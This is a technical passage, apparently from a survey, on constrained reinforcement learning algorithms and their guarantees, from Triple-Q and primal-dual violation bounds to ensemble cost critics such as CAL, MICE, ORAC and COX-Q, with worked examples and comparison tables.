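OptPess-PrimalDual stores an estimate of every transition probability, which takes S²AH numbers. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) avoids this with an algorithm called Triple-Q, which keeps only two tables, one for the future reward of each action and one for its future utility, and updates them after every step. According to the paper, Triple-Q was the first algorithm to achieve sublinear regret and zero signed violation without a transition model or a simulator.

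The third "Q" is a virtual queue Z, a term from the study of communication networks. The constraint keeps a utility above a threshold, and each shortfall adds to the queue, as when jobs arrive faster than a server can process them. Z acts as the multiplier, and the agent picks actions using the weight Z/η, with η = K^0.2.

A table of future rewards takes time to adapt to a new price, so Triple-Q changes the price only once per frame of K^0.6 episodes. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes these two time scales as the way Triple-Q handles the trade-off between regret and violation. At each update, Z grows by the average shortfall over the frame plus a tightening

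ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³)/K^0.2, with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH)·K).

The telescoping works as before, except that each unit of Z now corresponds to K^0.6 episodes' worth of violation. Z is of order K^0.2, so the multiplier term is of order K^0.8. The tightenings add up to Kε, also of order K^0.8, and cancel it. They also increase regret at the same rate, giving a regret bound of order H⁴√(SA)·K^0.8 divided by the slack. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks like K^−0.2, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times for a √K bound.

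Unlike OptPess-PrimalDual, Triple-Q doesn't need to know c0 or the slack. But the guarantee of zero violation holds only when

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/slack)⁵ and K ≥ e^{1/slack}.

In the small problem with a slack of 1, the first condition requires about 10⁵⁰ episodes. Wei and colleagues also built a neural-network version and ran it on a safe-control benchmark, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Costs that the multiplier doesn't track

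More recent work extends signed-total bounds to settings where the agent must also learn the features. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the transitions are linear in d unknown features. Its algorithm has to try random actions to learn the features, and the paper gives one bound for the policies that the algorithm returns and another that includes the random actions.

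If the algorithm explores with probability k^−p in episode k, the signed violation of the returned policies grows like K^{1/2+p}, and the exploratory actions add a term that grows like K^{1−p}. Constant exploration (p = 0) gives the returned policies a √K bound, but the added term is then linear in K. The total grows most slowly at p = 1/4, where both terms grow like K^{3/4}. For an agent that learns on real equipment, the K^{3/4} bound is the relevant one, because a collision during exploration does as much damage as any other.

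## Violations that cancel out, and the policy finally returned

A bound on the signed total violation permits an agent to swing between unsafe and over-cautious policies for as long as it trains. The cycle in the two-action example with η = 0.5 is a case of this. Here are its totals from episode 17, when the cycle begins:

| Episode | λ | Action | Cost minus budget | Signed total | Positive-part total |
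|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.60 | A | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.45 | B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 1.55 | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.65 | A | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 21 | 1.50 | B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The signed total returns to zero every five episodes, while the positive-part total grows by 0.6 and reaches about 1,200 after 10,000 episodes. The reward cancels in the same way, because three plays of B together earn 0.96 more than the best policy within budget and two plays of A together earn 0.96 less. Signed regret and signed violation therefore both stay near zero, although the agent is over budget in 60% of episodes.

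Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They trace the problem to the optimization method, which converges only on average, so a sharper analysis of the same algorithm would not remove it.

Müller and colleagues found in simulations that the problem also affects agents that don't jump to the best policy at each λ. They ran the gradient-like algorithm of Efroni and colleagues on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, and it kept exceeding its budget by similar amounts throughout training. A larger learning rate made it swing faster, but no learning rate made the swings smaller. They had to construct the cost so that it conflicted with the reward, because constraints drawn at random are usually easy to satisfy and cause no swings. Cancellation therefore matters most when satisfying the constraint means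 giving up a lot of reward.

### Damping the swings

Their remedy is to add a regularizer, a term that favours moderate solutions, to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + μ (Ent(π) + λ²/2).

The entropy Ent(π) measures how random the policy is, and μ is a small weight. The policy update maximizes this expression, so it prefers to spread its choices over several actions. The dual update minimizes it and becomes

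λ ← (1 − ημ) λ + η (C⁻(π) − τ), clipped to lie between 0 and λmax.

Each update now shrinks λ slightly before adding the excess. If the policy update solves the regularized problem exactly, the agent in the example follows the softmax rule given earlier, with μ in place of 0.1. λ can then settle at a value where the agent mixes the two actions.

However, λ stops moving when the shrinkage ημλ equals the increase η(C − τ), so the policy ends up over budget by μλ. With μ = 0.1, λ settles at 1.25 and the agent plays B 85% of the time, at a cost of 0.525. With μ = 0.01, the cost is 0.416. But a smaller μ makes the probability of B more sensitive to λ, and the swings return at η = 0.5, though they die out at η = 0.1. The regularization and the step size therefore have to shrink together, which slows learning.

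Müller and colleagues prove that the positive-part violation and the positive-part regret (the sum of the reward shortfalls alone) both grow at most like K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. They set μ to K^(−1/7), and they let the cap λmax grow like K^(1/14) because their violation bound for several constraints has a term proportional to 1/λmax. The excess per episode, μλmax, then shrinks like K^(−1/14), so the total over K episodes grows like K^(13/14).

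This was the first bound of its kind for a primal-dual algorithm, but it is weak. Ignoring constants, it limits the share of K episodes that are over budget by 0.1 or more to 10/K^(1/14), which falls below 100% only after 10¹⁴ episodes. The algorithm does much better in the simulations, where its swings die out. However, Müller and colleagues chose the parameters for those simulations by experiment, because the theoretical ones were too cautious.

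Tightening the budget by ε can remove the excess in the example. It moves the resting point to τ + μλ − ε, so with μ = 0.01 a tightening of 0.016 brings the cost back to 0.4. Zuo and colleagues do this in their FlexDOME algorithm, where μ and ε both shrink like k^(−1/6). In OptPess-PrimalDual the tightenings only had to cover the total error across episodes. In FlexDOME ε has to be at least as large as the error in each episode, because a surplus in one episode can't offset an excess in another.

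Error in the estimated model limits how fast the tightening can shrink. This error adds up to about √k over k episodes. With FlexDOME's step sizes, that leaves a cost error of about k^(−1/6) in episode k, so the tightening can't shrink any faster. Over K episodes, the reward lost to the tightening adds up to K^(5/6), while the positive-part violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors.

The constant again includes an early phase in which the tightening exceeds half the slack and the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode. In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the tightening by 10⁻⁵ to make it less conservative. FlexDOME then stayed close to zero violation on random CMDPs with 20 states. When the budget was fixed, it earned slightly less reward than a regularized method without tightening. Removing the regularization brought the swings back. These results support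 the mechanism, but the theorem covers a tightening 100,000 times larger than the one tested.

### A multiplier with two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, get better rates without regularization. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, abandons the gradual dual update. After running policy πk, it sets

λk = (H + 1)/slack if C⁻(πk) > τ, and λk = 0 otherwise,

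where the slack is that of the safest policy. With several constraints, each multiplier follows this rule separately. CPD-PO then uses λk to score πk, the policy that has just run. In a plain primal-dual method, by contrast, the penalty in an episode depends on the costs of earlier policies.

In the two-action example the high value is 2/0.3, or about 6.7. Here is how different policies score with exact costs, compared with their scores at the constant multiplier λ* = 1.6:

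| Probability of B | True cost | Score at λ = 1.6 | Score under the two-valued rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.33 |

The two-valued rule removes the tie at λ*. The best policy within budget scores highest, and no policy can score above 0.68. Stradi and colleagues prove in general that, with multipliers this large, exceeding the budget never raises a policy's score above the constrained optimum.

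This stops the cancellation. Every episode now falls short of the optimum by zero or more, so a bound on the sum of the shortfalls limits each kind of error separately. The bound comes from the policy update, for which CPD-PO uses PO-DB, an existing algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. PO-DB guarantees that the agent's total score is at most about √K below that of any fixed policy. An agent that alternated between A and B would fall short by 0.48 and 1.01 in turn. Its total loss would grow linearly with K, which PO-DB's guarantee rules out in the long run.

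The multiplier's high value, (H + 1)/slack, has two parts. With H/slack alone, the penalty for a violation already offsets any reward gained from it. The additional 1/slack makes every unit of excess add at least 1/slack to the shortfall. Since the shortfalls sum to roughly √K/slack, the excesses sum to roughly √K, and the slack drops out of the violation bound. The slack remains in the regret bound, which also grows like √K.

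The rule uses the optimistic cost because a pessimistic one would often apply the high penalty to the best policy. However, the optimistic cost gives weak protection early on. With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the paper's bonus for B stays above 0.2 for about the first 1,500 plays, so B's optimistic cost is below 0.4. An agent that always plays B would exceed the budget in all those episodes without incurring a penalty.

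| Algorithm | Positive-part violation | Positive-part regret | Does the last policy converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized method of Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes |
| FlexDOME | constant, up to logarithms | K^(5/6) | yes |
| CPD-PO | √K | √K | no guarantee |

All three algorithms need a lower bound on the slack, because they use it to set the largest multiplier.

### Which policy to deploy

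If training takes place in a simulator, violations along the way may be harmless, and what matters is the policy returned at the end. A plain primal-dual method has no obvious policy to return. In the two-action example, the last policy is "always A" or "always B", depending on when training stops, so its cost is 0.1 or 0.6.

Many guarantees therefore apply to the mixture of all K policies. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) explains that the mixture is run by drawing one of the policies uniformly at random. Its expected cost is the average of the policies' expected costs, so the mixture meets the budget if the signed total of the violations is at or below zero. This can happen even when some policies exceed the budget, because lower costs from the others offset the excess.

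The timing of the draw matters a great deal. If an operator draws a new policy for every episode in the example, the average cost is 0.4. If the operator draws once and installs that policy in a machine for a year, there is a 60% chance that the machine incurs a cost of 0.6 per episode all year. The expected cost before the draw is 0.4 in both cases. The mixture also requires storing every policy, which is a burden when each one is a large neural network.

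One can instead merge the policies into one, but not by averaging their action probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses the left or right room, and the only cost is 1 for pressing a button in the right room. One policy goes left, but would press the button if it were in the right room. The other goes right and doesn't press it. Neither incurs a cost. A policy with the averaged probabilities goes right half the time and presses the button on half of those occasions, for an expected cost of 0.25. The correct method is to average how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Only the second policy reaches the right room, so the merged policy never presses the button.

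A guarantee for the last policy avoids both the draw and the merging. Müller and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their regularized updates when the agent can compute every policy's value exactly. The updates need on the order of α⁻¹⁰ steps to come within α of both the best reward and the budget. For FlexDOME with constant parameters, Zuo and colleagues give α⁻⁴ log(1/α) steps, after which the policy has no violation. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the first bound is 10 billion steps and the second is about 23,000.

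### How many samples a safe policy needs

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* showed in 2021 that an algorithm can achieve zero constraint violation without learning more slowly. The number of samples needed to come within α of the best reward grows like 1/α⁵ for Triple-Q and like 1/α² for the paper's algorithm, CSPDA. Unlike Triple-Q, CSPDA assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any given state and action.

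CSPDA optimizes the visit frequencies directly. One set of multipliers penalizes violations of the tightened constraints, and another penalizes frequencies that no policy could produce under the true transitions. After the last step, CSPDA averages the frequencies and converts them into a single policy. The tightening reduces the reward by at most ε/slack, with rewards scaled so that a policy's value is at most 1.

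The guarantee covers the expected cost averaged over training runs, so an individual run may still return an unsafe policy. The experiment simulated a queue with room for five customers 200 times. With the tightening, the constraints were satisfied on average and the reward was about the same as without it, but these averages don't show how many runs were unsafe.

Liu, Li and Yang achieve 1/α² without a simulator and with a guarantee that holds with high probability. In every episode, their algorithm

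1. solves the estimated problem with many alternating policy and dual updates, starting again from λ = 0, with the optimistic cost and the adjusted budget described earlier, and with λ rounded to a grid;
2. runs a mixture of the policies from those updates for one episode;
3. re-estimates the transitions only if the number of visits to some state and action at some step has doubled.

λ restarts in every episode, so it doesn't record past violations as it does in OptPess-PrimalDual. It is used only to solve the current estimated problem.

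The algorithm re-estimates the model infrequently because the proof has to cover every possible history of visit counts at which the model might change. The doubling schedule limits the number of these histories. In the ten-state problem, the model changes at most about 11,000 times in 5 million episodes.

If the returned policy may exceed the budget by α, the algorithm needs on the order of

SAH³/α²

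episodes, the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. For zero violation it needs

SAH⁵/(α² slack²).

Both match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, except that the lower bound for zero violation was proved for infinite-horizon problems with a generative model.

The factor of (H/slack)² between the two sample sizes comes from the tightening described earlier. The estimation error must be at most ε, which is about H/slack times smaller than α. Because the error falls like 1/√K, reducing it to ε takes about (H/slack)² times as many episodes as reducing it to α.

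In the ten-state problem with α = 1, a tenth of the largest possible reward, learning with small violations allowed requires about 50,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zero violation requires 5 million episodes with a slack of 1 and 500 million with a slack of 0.1. Solving the estimated problem once with a slack of 1 also takes on the order of a million updates, each of which computes a best policy from scratch.

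"Zero violation" here applies to the returned policy, a mixture over all episodes. The agent can exceed the budget during training because it uses the optimistic cost throughout.

Requiring zero violation takes even more samples when there are several constraints. Buckley and colleagues study m constraints with a generative model, and their sample size grows like m if small violations are allowed but like m³ if none are. With ten constraints, these factors are 10 and 1,000. The factor of m for small violations comes from the multiplier grid, which has to cover every combination of m values, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to m. These are only upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller.

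### When the data are fixed

A hospital or a robotics company may have plenty of old records but not want a learning algorithm to experiment. The agent then can't reduce its uncertainty by trying an action, so the bonuses never shrink. Optimism becomes dangerous because it draws the agent towards actions with little data, and no new data will correct the mistake.

DPDL, the algorithm in Chen, Zhang and Wen's *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, uses no bonus. It keeps a policy close to the data by letting it visit a state and take an action there at most ψ times as often as that pair occurs in the data. It also tightens the constraints by an amount proportional to α and the slack.

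To estimate a policy's cost from records of other policies, DPDL weights each record by how much more often the new policy would visit that state and take that action. A large weight on a rare record makes the estimate very noisy, so ψ caps the weights. This cap serves the same purpose as a bonus in other methods.

Suppose B makes up 1% of the records. The best policy plays B with probability 0.6, 60 times as often, so ψ must be at least 60. Chen and colleagues call this smallest sufficient value the concentrability coefficient, C*. With ψ = 20, the agent can play B at most 20% of the time, so it stays well within budget and earns 0.36 instead of 0.68.

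The limit can also exclude every safe policy. If the records contain A only 1% of the time, then with ψ = 20 the agent must play B at least 80% of the time, at a cost of 0.5 or more. No tightening or multiplier can help, because every policy the limit allows exceeds the budget.

With ψ of order C*, DPDL returns a policy that, with high probability, is within order α of the best reward and has no violation, using on the order of

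min(SA, S + m) · C* / (φ² (1 − γ)⁴ α²)

records, where φ is the slack rescaled to the average cost per step and γ is the discount factor. This is close to the best possible, since no algorithm can avoid the dependence on S, A, m and C*, and only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) separates the general lower bound from DPDL's sample size. Chen and colleagues also prove that without slack no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation.

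If ψ is below C* but the permitted policies still include a strictly safe one, the guarantee is weaker and allows a violation as large as the reward lost because of the limit, which is 0.32 in the example with ψ = 20. This bound is very loose in the example because no permitted policy comes near the budget. For the usual case where the designer doesn't know C*, Chen and colleagues give an adaptive version of DPDL with the same sample size.

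## Upper-bound cost critics in deep reinforcement learning

The guarantees so far rely on a table of states, features that make the problem linear, or a class of functions that the designer knows in advance. A neural-network cost critic has no such guarantee, and training tends to push its estimates down.

### How the error builds up

The cost critic learns from single steps. If action a in state s costs c and leads to state s′, training moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards the target

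c + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′ and γ is the discount factor. Since the policy tends to pick an a′ whose cost the critic underestimates, the target inherits the error.

In the earlier example of two equally costly actions, with estimates that were off by 0.1 in either direction, the lower estimate was 0.05 too low on average. Now suppose every step costs 0.1 whatever the agent does, and γ = 0.99, so that the true future cost is 10. If the critic makes errors of this size in every state, its average prediction Q settles where

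Q = 0.1 + 0.99 (Q − 0.05),

which gives Q = 5.05. Errors of 1% in single predictions have halved the estimate, and a policy with a true cost of 10 appears to meet a budget of 6.

This is an extreme case, because the policy here is optimized only for cost. At λ = 0, cost has no effect on the policy, so it does not favor actions whose cost is underestimated. The bias grows with λ, so it tends to be largest when the constraint is hardest to meet.

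When an agent picks an action whose cost the critic underestimates, it then observes the true cost, which should correct the error. Off-policy methods delay this correction because they train on a buffer of old data. If the buffer holds a million steps and the critic trains on random batches of 256, fewer than one batch in four contains any of the latest 1,000 steps.

Cost critics can underestimate costs even when they are not trained on old data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* measured this bias in two methods that learn only from the current policy's data. One adjusts λ with a feedback controller, and the other solves the constrained problem directly in small policy steps. In both, the critic's predictions were consistently below the average cost over 1,000 episodes.

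Reward critics have the opposite problem, overestimation, because the policy seeks out high predictions. A common fix is to train two critics and use the lower prediction; for cost, the equivalent is to use the higher one. In the example with errors of 0.1, taking the higher of two independent critics for each action changes the average error from −0.05 to +0.0125. If both critics make the same errors, it stays at −0.05. Real critics fall between these two cases. In the same study, using the higher prediction reduced the underestimation on two navigation tasks but did not remove it, which the study attributes to the two networks remaining correlated.

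### CAL's ensemble of critics

Wu and colleagues use more critics and add a margin that depends on how much they disagree. Their algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian or CAL, trains E cost critics with the same architecture but different initial weights. The pessimistic estimate is

C⁺(s, a) = mean(Q₁, …, Q_E) + κ · std(Q₁, …, Q_E),

where std is the standard deviation across the critics. CAL uses four critics for simulated walking and running robots and six for navigation tasks. κ is 0.5 in every task except one, where it is 0.8.

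To compare C⁺ with a budget, we first have to convert the budget, because the critic predicts a discounted sum of future costs and the budget applies to a whole episode. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give the usual formula, which multiplies the episode budget by

(1 − γᵀ) / (T (1 − γ)),

where T is the episode length. With a budget of 10, episodes of 400 steps and γ = 0.975, the critic's limit is 1.0. This assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. Suppose four critics predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their mean is 0.95, which is within the limit, but their standard deviation is 0.11, so C⁺ is 1.006 and λ rises slightly.

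CAL uses C⁺ in both the policy update and the dual update, which protects against an underestimated cost. Each critic's target uses that critic's own prediction for the next state, without a bonus. The count-based algorithms add a bonus at every step, so their estimates accumulate the margins for all later steps. CAL adds a single margin at the end, and any bias accumulated in the targets is already in the critics' mean.

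### A price that responds at once

CAL's policy update also has an extra quadratic penalty, from a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian:

choose π to maximize R̂(π) − λ (C⁺(π) − τ) − (ν/2) (C⁺(π) − τ)²,

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is so far below budget that λ + ν (C⁺ − τ) is negative, the update maximizes reward alone. In the gradient, the quadratic term amounts to replacing λ with an effective price

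λ̃ = max(0, λ + ν (C⁺(π) − τ)).

With λ = 1.6, a budget of 0.4 and ν = 10 (CAL's value for most tasks), the effective multiplier is 2.6 at a pessimistic cost estimate of 0.5, 0.6 at an estimate of 0.3, and zero below 0.24. A plain Lagrange multiplier takes many updates to change this much.

The quadratic term also removes the tie that made the two-action example swing between A and B. With exact costs, the policy that maximizes the new objective has a cost of

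0.4 + (1.6 − λ)/ν.

At λ = 0 this is 0.56, so the agent plays B 92% of the time. At λ = 1.6 it is exactly 0.4, and "always B" is no longer a best response. With η = 0.5, each dual update closes 5% of λ's remaining gap to 1.6. The excesses along the way total 3.2, as with the plain dual update, because λ still has to rise to 1.6. After that they stop, whereas the plain method adds 0.6 to the positive-part violation every five episodes.

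Wu and colleagues prove that the quadratic term does not change which policies are locally optimal if the optimal multiplier is positive whenever the constraint binds. They also prove that, for a large enough ν, a measure of how fast the policy and λ change decreases steadily near a local optimum. The proof assumes continuous time and treats the estimated cost as a fixed function of the policy, but the critics also change during training.

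### From stable policies to smaller margins

The ensemble margin gives the agent no information about how to reduce it, but Wu and colleagues argue that the quadratic term reduces it indirectly. A policy that stays near one local optimum keeps collecting data from the same region, so the critics learn that region well and their standard deviation there falls. C⁺ then moves down towards the true cost, and the agent can use more of the budget.

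Their measurements on two tasks fit this account. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, C⁺ started above the measured cost and approached it, while the standard deviation fell towards zero. CAL with the quadratic term also had fewer violations and smaller swings than a version with only the ensemble bound and a much larger κ.

However, the standard deviation also falls if the critics come to agree on a wrong prediction. The policy's stability also depends on the critics, so the two can destabilize each other. If the policy moves into unfamiliar states, the critics may disagree more, which raises both C⁺ and λ and shifts the policy again.

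### How well CAL works

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on the speed-limited robots and on navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, averaging results over six random seeds. CAL earned more reward than three off-policy baselines when data were limited. With far fewer samples and constraint violations, it reached about the same reward as the best on-policy methods, which trained for five million steps. None of the five on-policy baselines met the constraint on every task.

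The experiments that vary one setting at a time are more informative about the margin:

- With κ = 0, violations rose significantly, and on two of the button tasks the final policy never met the constraint. A larger κ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also lowered reward.
- With ν = 0, performance swung severely. A very large ν damped the swings but slowed the growth in reward.
- More critics generally lowered the cost, although the effect was small on the easier tasks.

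CAL makes 20 gradient updates per environment step on most tasks, while the baselines mostly used their lower default settings. To check whether this explained the gap, Wu and colleagues ran the off-policy baselines with 1, 10 and 20 updates on two tasks. More updates increased the baselines' reward but did not improve their constraint satisfaction.

CAL's settings do not always transfer to other costs. For speed-limited robots, Wu and colleagues used the speed itself as the cost, which gives information at every step. When Li and colleagues reran CAL with a cost of 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it, 20 updates per step quickly made the policy too cautious, so they used 1 instead. A κ that is reasonable in one setup can therefore be excessive in another.

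Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers. The aim was to maximize total payments while giving each advertiser a target return on investment. Over four weeks, the platform collected 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers, and the policy could change only once a week. A week of bidding with a fixed policy makes mistakes costly, so caution should be useful here. The results for the last two weeks, with payments on a normalized scale, were:

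| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violation rate, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violation rate, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
| CUP (on-policy) | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CVPO (off-policy) | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |

CAL did best on both measures. Another baseline scored exactly 0 payments in week 3, which suggests that the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios between the payments mean little. CAL's policy still missed the return target about 17% of the time, so its caution lowered the violation rate by a few percentage points but left most violations in place.

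### Raising the targets near remembered hazards

MICE, the algorithm from the study of underestimation in on-policy methods, puts the correction where CAL leaves it out, in the critic's targets. It stores unsafe states from the previous round of data collection and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost. The target becomes

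c + β cᴵ + γ Q(s′, a′),

where cᴵ is the extra cost and β is its weight. After each update, MICE compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost of sampled trajectories. It raises β if the prediction was too low and lowers it if the prediction was too high. So MICE sets the margin from the measured error, while CAL uses disagreement between critics as a substitute.

MICE was tested on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six seeds and ten million steps each. It reduced violations on the navigation tasks and had none on the speed-limited robots throughout training, with reward similar to or better than the baselines'. The gap between its predicted and measured cost shrank towards zero. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A bigger margin in the targets therefore doesn't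 reliably make training safer, and it matters where the agent applies the margin.

The theory behind MICE is weaker than these results. Its bound on the cost after a policy update is

J(π_new) ≤ τ − I + √(2φ) · γ · e/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the discounted total of the extra costs, φ is the limit on how far one update may move the policy, and e is the largest expected cost advantage in any state (how much the new policy's action adds to the predicted cost). With the experiments' values of γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400e. Even if e is only 0.1, the bound allows a cost 140 above the budget, when the budget is 25.

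By a separate theorem, the critic converges to the correct values if it stores them in a table. It converges because the formula for β includes a factor γⁿ, which shrinks with the number of updates n and is below 1% after 460 updates. The extra cost therefore fades on a fixed schedule, even if the critic is still wrong.

### Optimism for exploration only

Much of the theory subtracts the bonus from the cost so that the agent keeps exploring. Two recent off-policy methods subtract it only when choosing actions during training, and keep the learning updates cautious.

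McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a method called WCSAC. WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5% of episodes, instead of the average over all episodes. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Their algorithm, ORAC, keeps WCSAC's cautious updates for the policy and λ, but collects data with a separate exploration policy. At each step, it shifts the policy's average action in the direction that increases

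R⁺(s, a) − λ̄ C⁻(s, a).

R⁺ is the mean of two reward critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and C⁻ is the CVaR of the cost after subtracting a multiple of the cost critics' disagreement. The Lagrange multiplier λ̄ falls when C⁻ is below budget and rises when it is above. A cap on how far the exploration policy can shift keeps it close to the policy the agent is learning.

A small maze shows why this helps. The short path to the goal usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a guard probability of 15%, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget of 5. Its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long path. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of ten training runs, and ORAC found it in all of them. With a guard probability of 10%, WCSAC found it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. The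 remaining WCSAC runs got stuck and took neither path.

ORAC's gains are modest in larger tasks. On a button-pressing task with a budget of 10 for the worst half of episodes, ORAC's cost in those episodes was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, at nearly the same reward. The standard deviations across seeds were 3.5 and 2.8, both larger than the difference in cost. In a building-energy simulation with a budget of 720 for the worst 5% of months, ORAC's reward was −1,299 at a cost of 703, and WCSAC's was −1,418 at a cost of 700. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

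Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to control the cost of exploration too. Like ORAC, it uses an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost to choose a direction, but it then applies three limits:

- If the mean cost estimate is within the limit, exploration follows the reward alone. Otherwise, COX-Q takes the Lagrangian direction and removes any part of it that would lower the optimistic reward or raise the optimistic cost.
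- The agent moves in this direction only until the mean cost estimate reaches the limit. If the estimate is 0.8, the limit is 1.0 and each unit of movement adds 0.1, it stops after 2 units.
- The largest permitted movement shrinks when the cost that the agent actually incurred in recent steps is too high.

Each of COX-Q's cost critics predicts a set of quantiles that describe the distribution of future cost. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all critics and discards the lowest ones, which raises the average. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding too many quantiles slows learning, so COX-Q uses the CVaR of the cost in the policy and dual updates instead. It also keeps CAL's quadratic term.

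In ten-seed experiments on the speed-limited robots, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget, while the baselines exceeded it on one or more tasks. On the navigation tasks, its reward matched or exceeded that of the off-policy baselines, but removing the exploration strategy changed little. The reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so the limits on direction rarely had any effect.

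In a driving simulator, the differences between the methods were larger:

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Collisions in 2,000 test episodes: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Li and colleagues built the version of ORAC compared here on their own quantile critics. Its unrestricted optimism more than doubled the number of unsafe events in training, compared with CAL. In overtaking, it nearly matched COX-Q's collision count, but only by failing to reach the goal in time in 887 of the 2,000 test episodes. COX-Q had more unsafe events in training than CAL in every scenario and fewer collisions afterwards, as we would expect if exploration makes training less safe but the final policy safer.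 But Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

No method in the table came close to meeting the cost limit. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, which permits 2 events in 2,000 episodes. COX-Q's best result was 14 events, at the intersection (12 collisions and 2 departures from the road). Li and colleagues set the limit this low so that the agent would always exceed it and reward and cost would often conflict.

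The four methods differ in where they apply caution and in how they collect data:

| Method | Where it applies caution | How it collects data |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | ensemble bound in policy and dual updates | current policy |
| MICE | extra cost near remembered hazards, in the critic's targets | current policy |
| ORAC | CVaR of cost in policy and dual updates | shifted towards high R⁺ and low C⁻ |
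| COX-Q | lowest cost quantiles discarded, or CVaR | shifted as in ORAC, with limits |

### Is it really an upper confidence bound?

Wu and colleagues call C⁺ an upper confidence bound or, more carefully, an approximate one. They interpret the critics as samples from a probability distribution over the true cost, given the data. If that distribution is normal and the ensemble captures it perfectly, a margin of 0.5 standard deviations covers the true cost of a given state and action 69% of the time. Covering it 95% of the time would need κ = 1.64. The count-based bounds hold for all states, actions and episodes at once with probability 1 − δ. When the budget is on average cost, covering the true average is easier if errors in different states are independent, because they partly cancel, but errors in the same direction don't.

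The interpretation is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues call the ensemble "bootstrapped", which normally means that each member trains on its own random resample of the data. CAL's critics all train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights, so their disagreement reflects the effect of those weights and misses any error they share. Suppose the true cost is 1.0 and four critics predict 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.11, so with κ = 0.5 the bound is 0.76. κ would have to be about 2.7 for the bound to reach the true cost. Adding more critics with the same shared error of −0.3 wouldn't help.

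So κ has no fixed statistical meaning. Engineers tune it until training behaves well, and its effect depends on the number of critics, the number of updates per step and how often costs occur.

Rare costs are the hardest case because an agent that hasn't yet hit a hazard has only zeros in its cost data. All the critics learn to predict about zero, so the margin is about zero too. CAL's C⁺ overestimated the cost early in training on Hopper, but not on a button task with rare costs. On COX-Q's navigation tasks, the critics underestimated the cost early on, and the policies went over budget in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that this bias, more than the exploration strategy, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They also say COX-Q's main limitation is the reliability of its uncertainty estimate, because pooling the quantiles gives all the critics similar training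 signals and may make them too alike in unfamiliar states.

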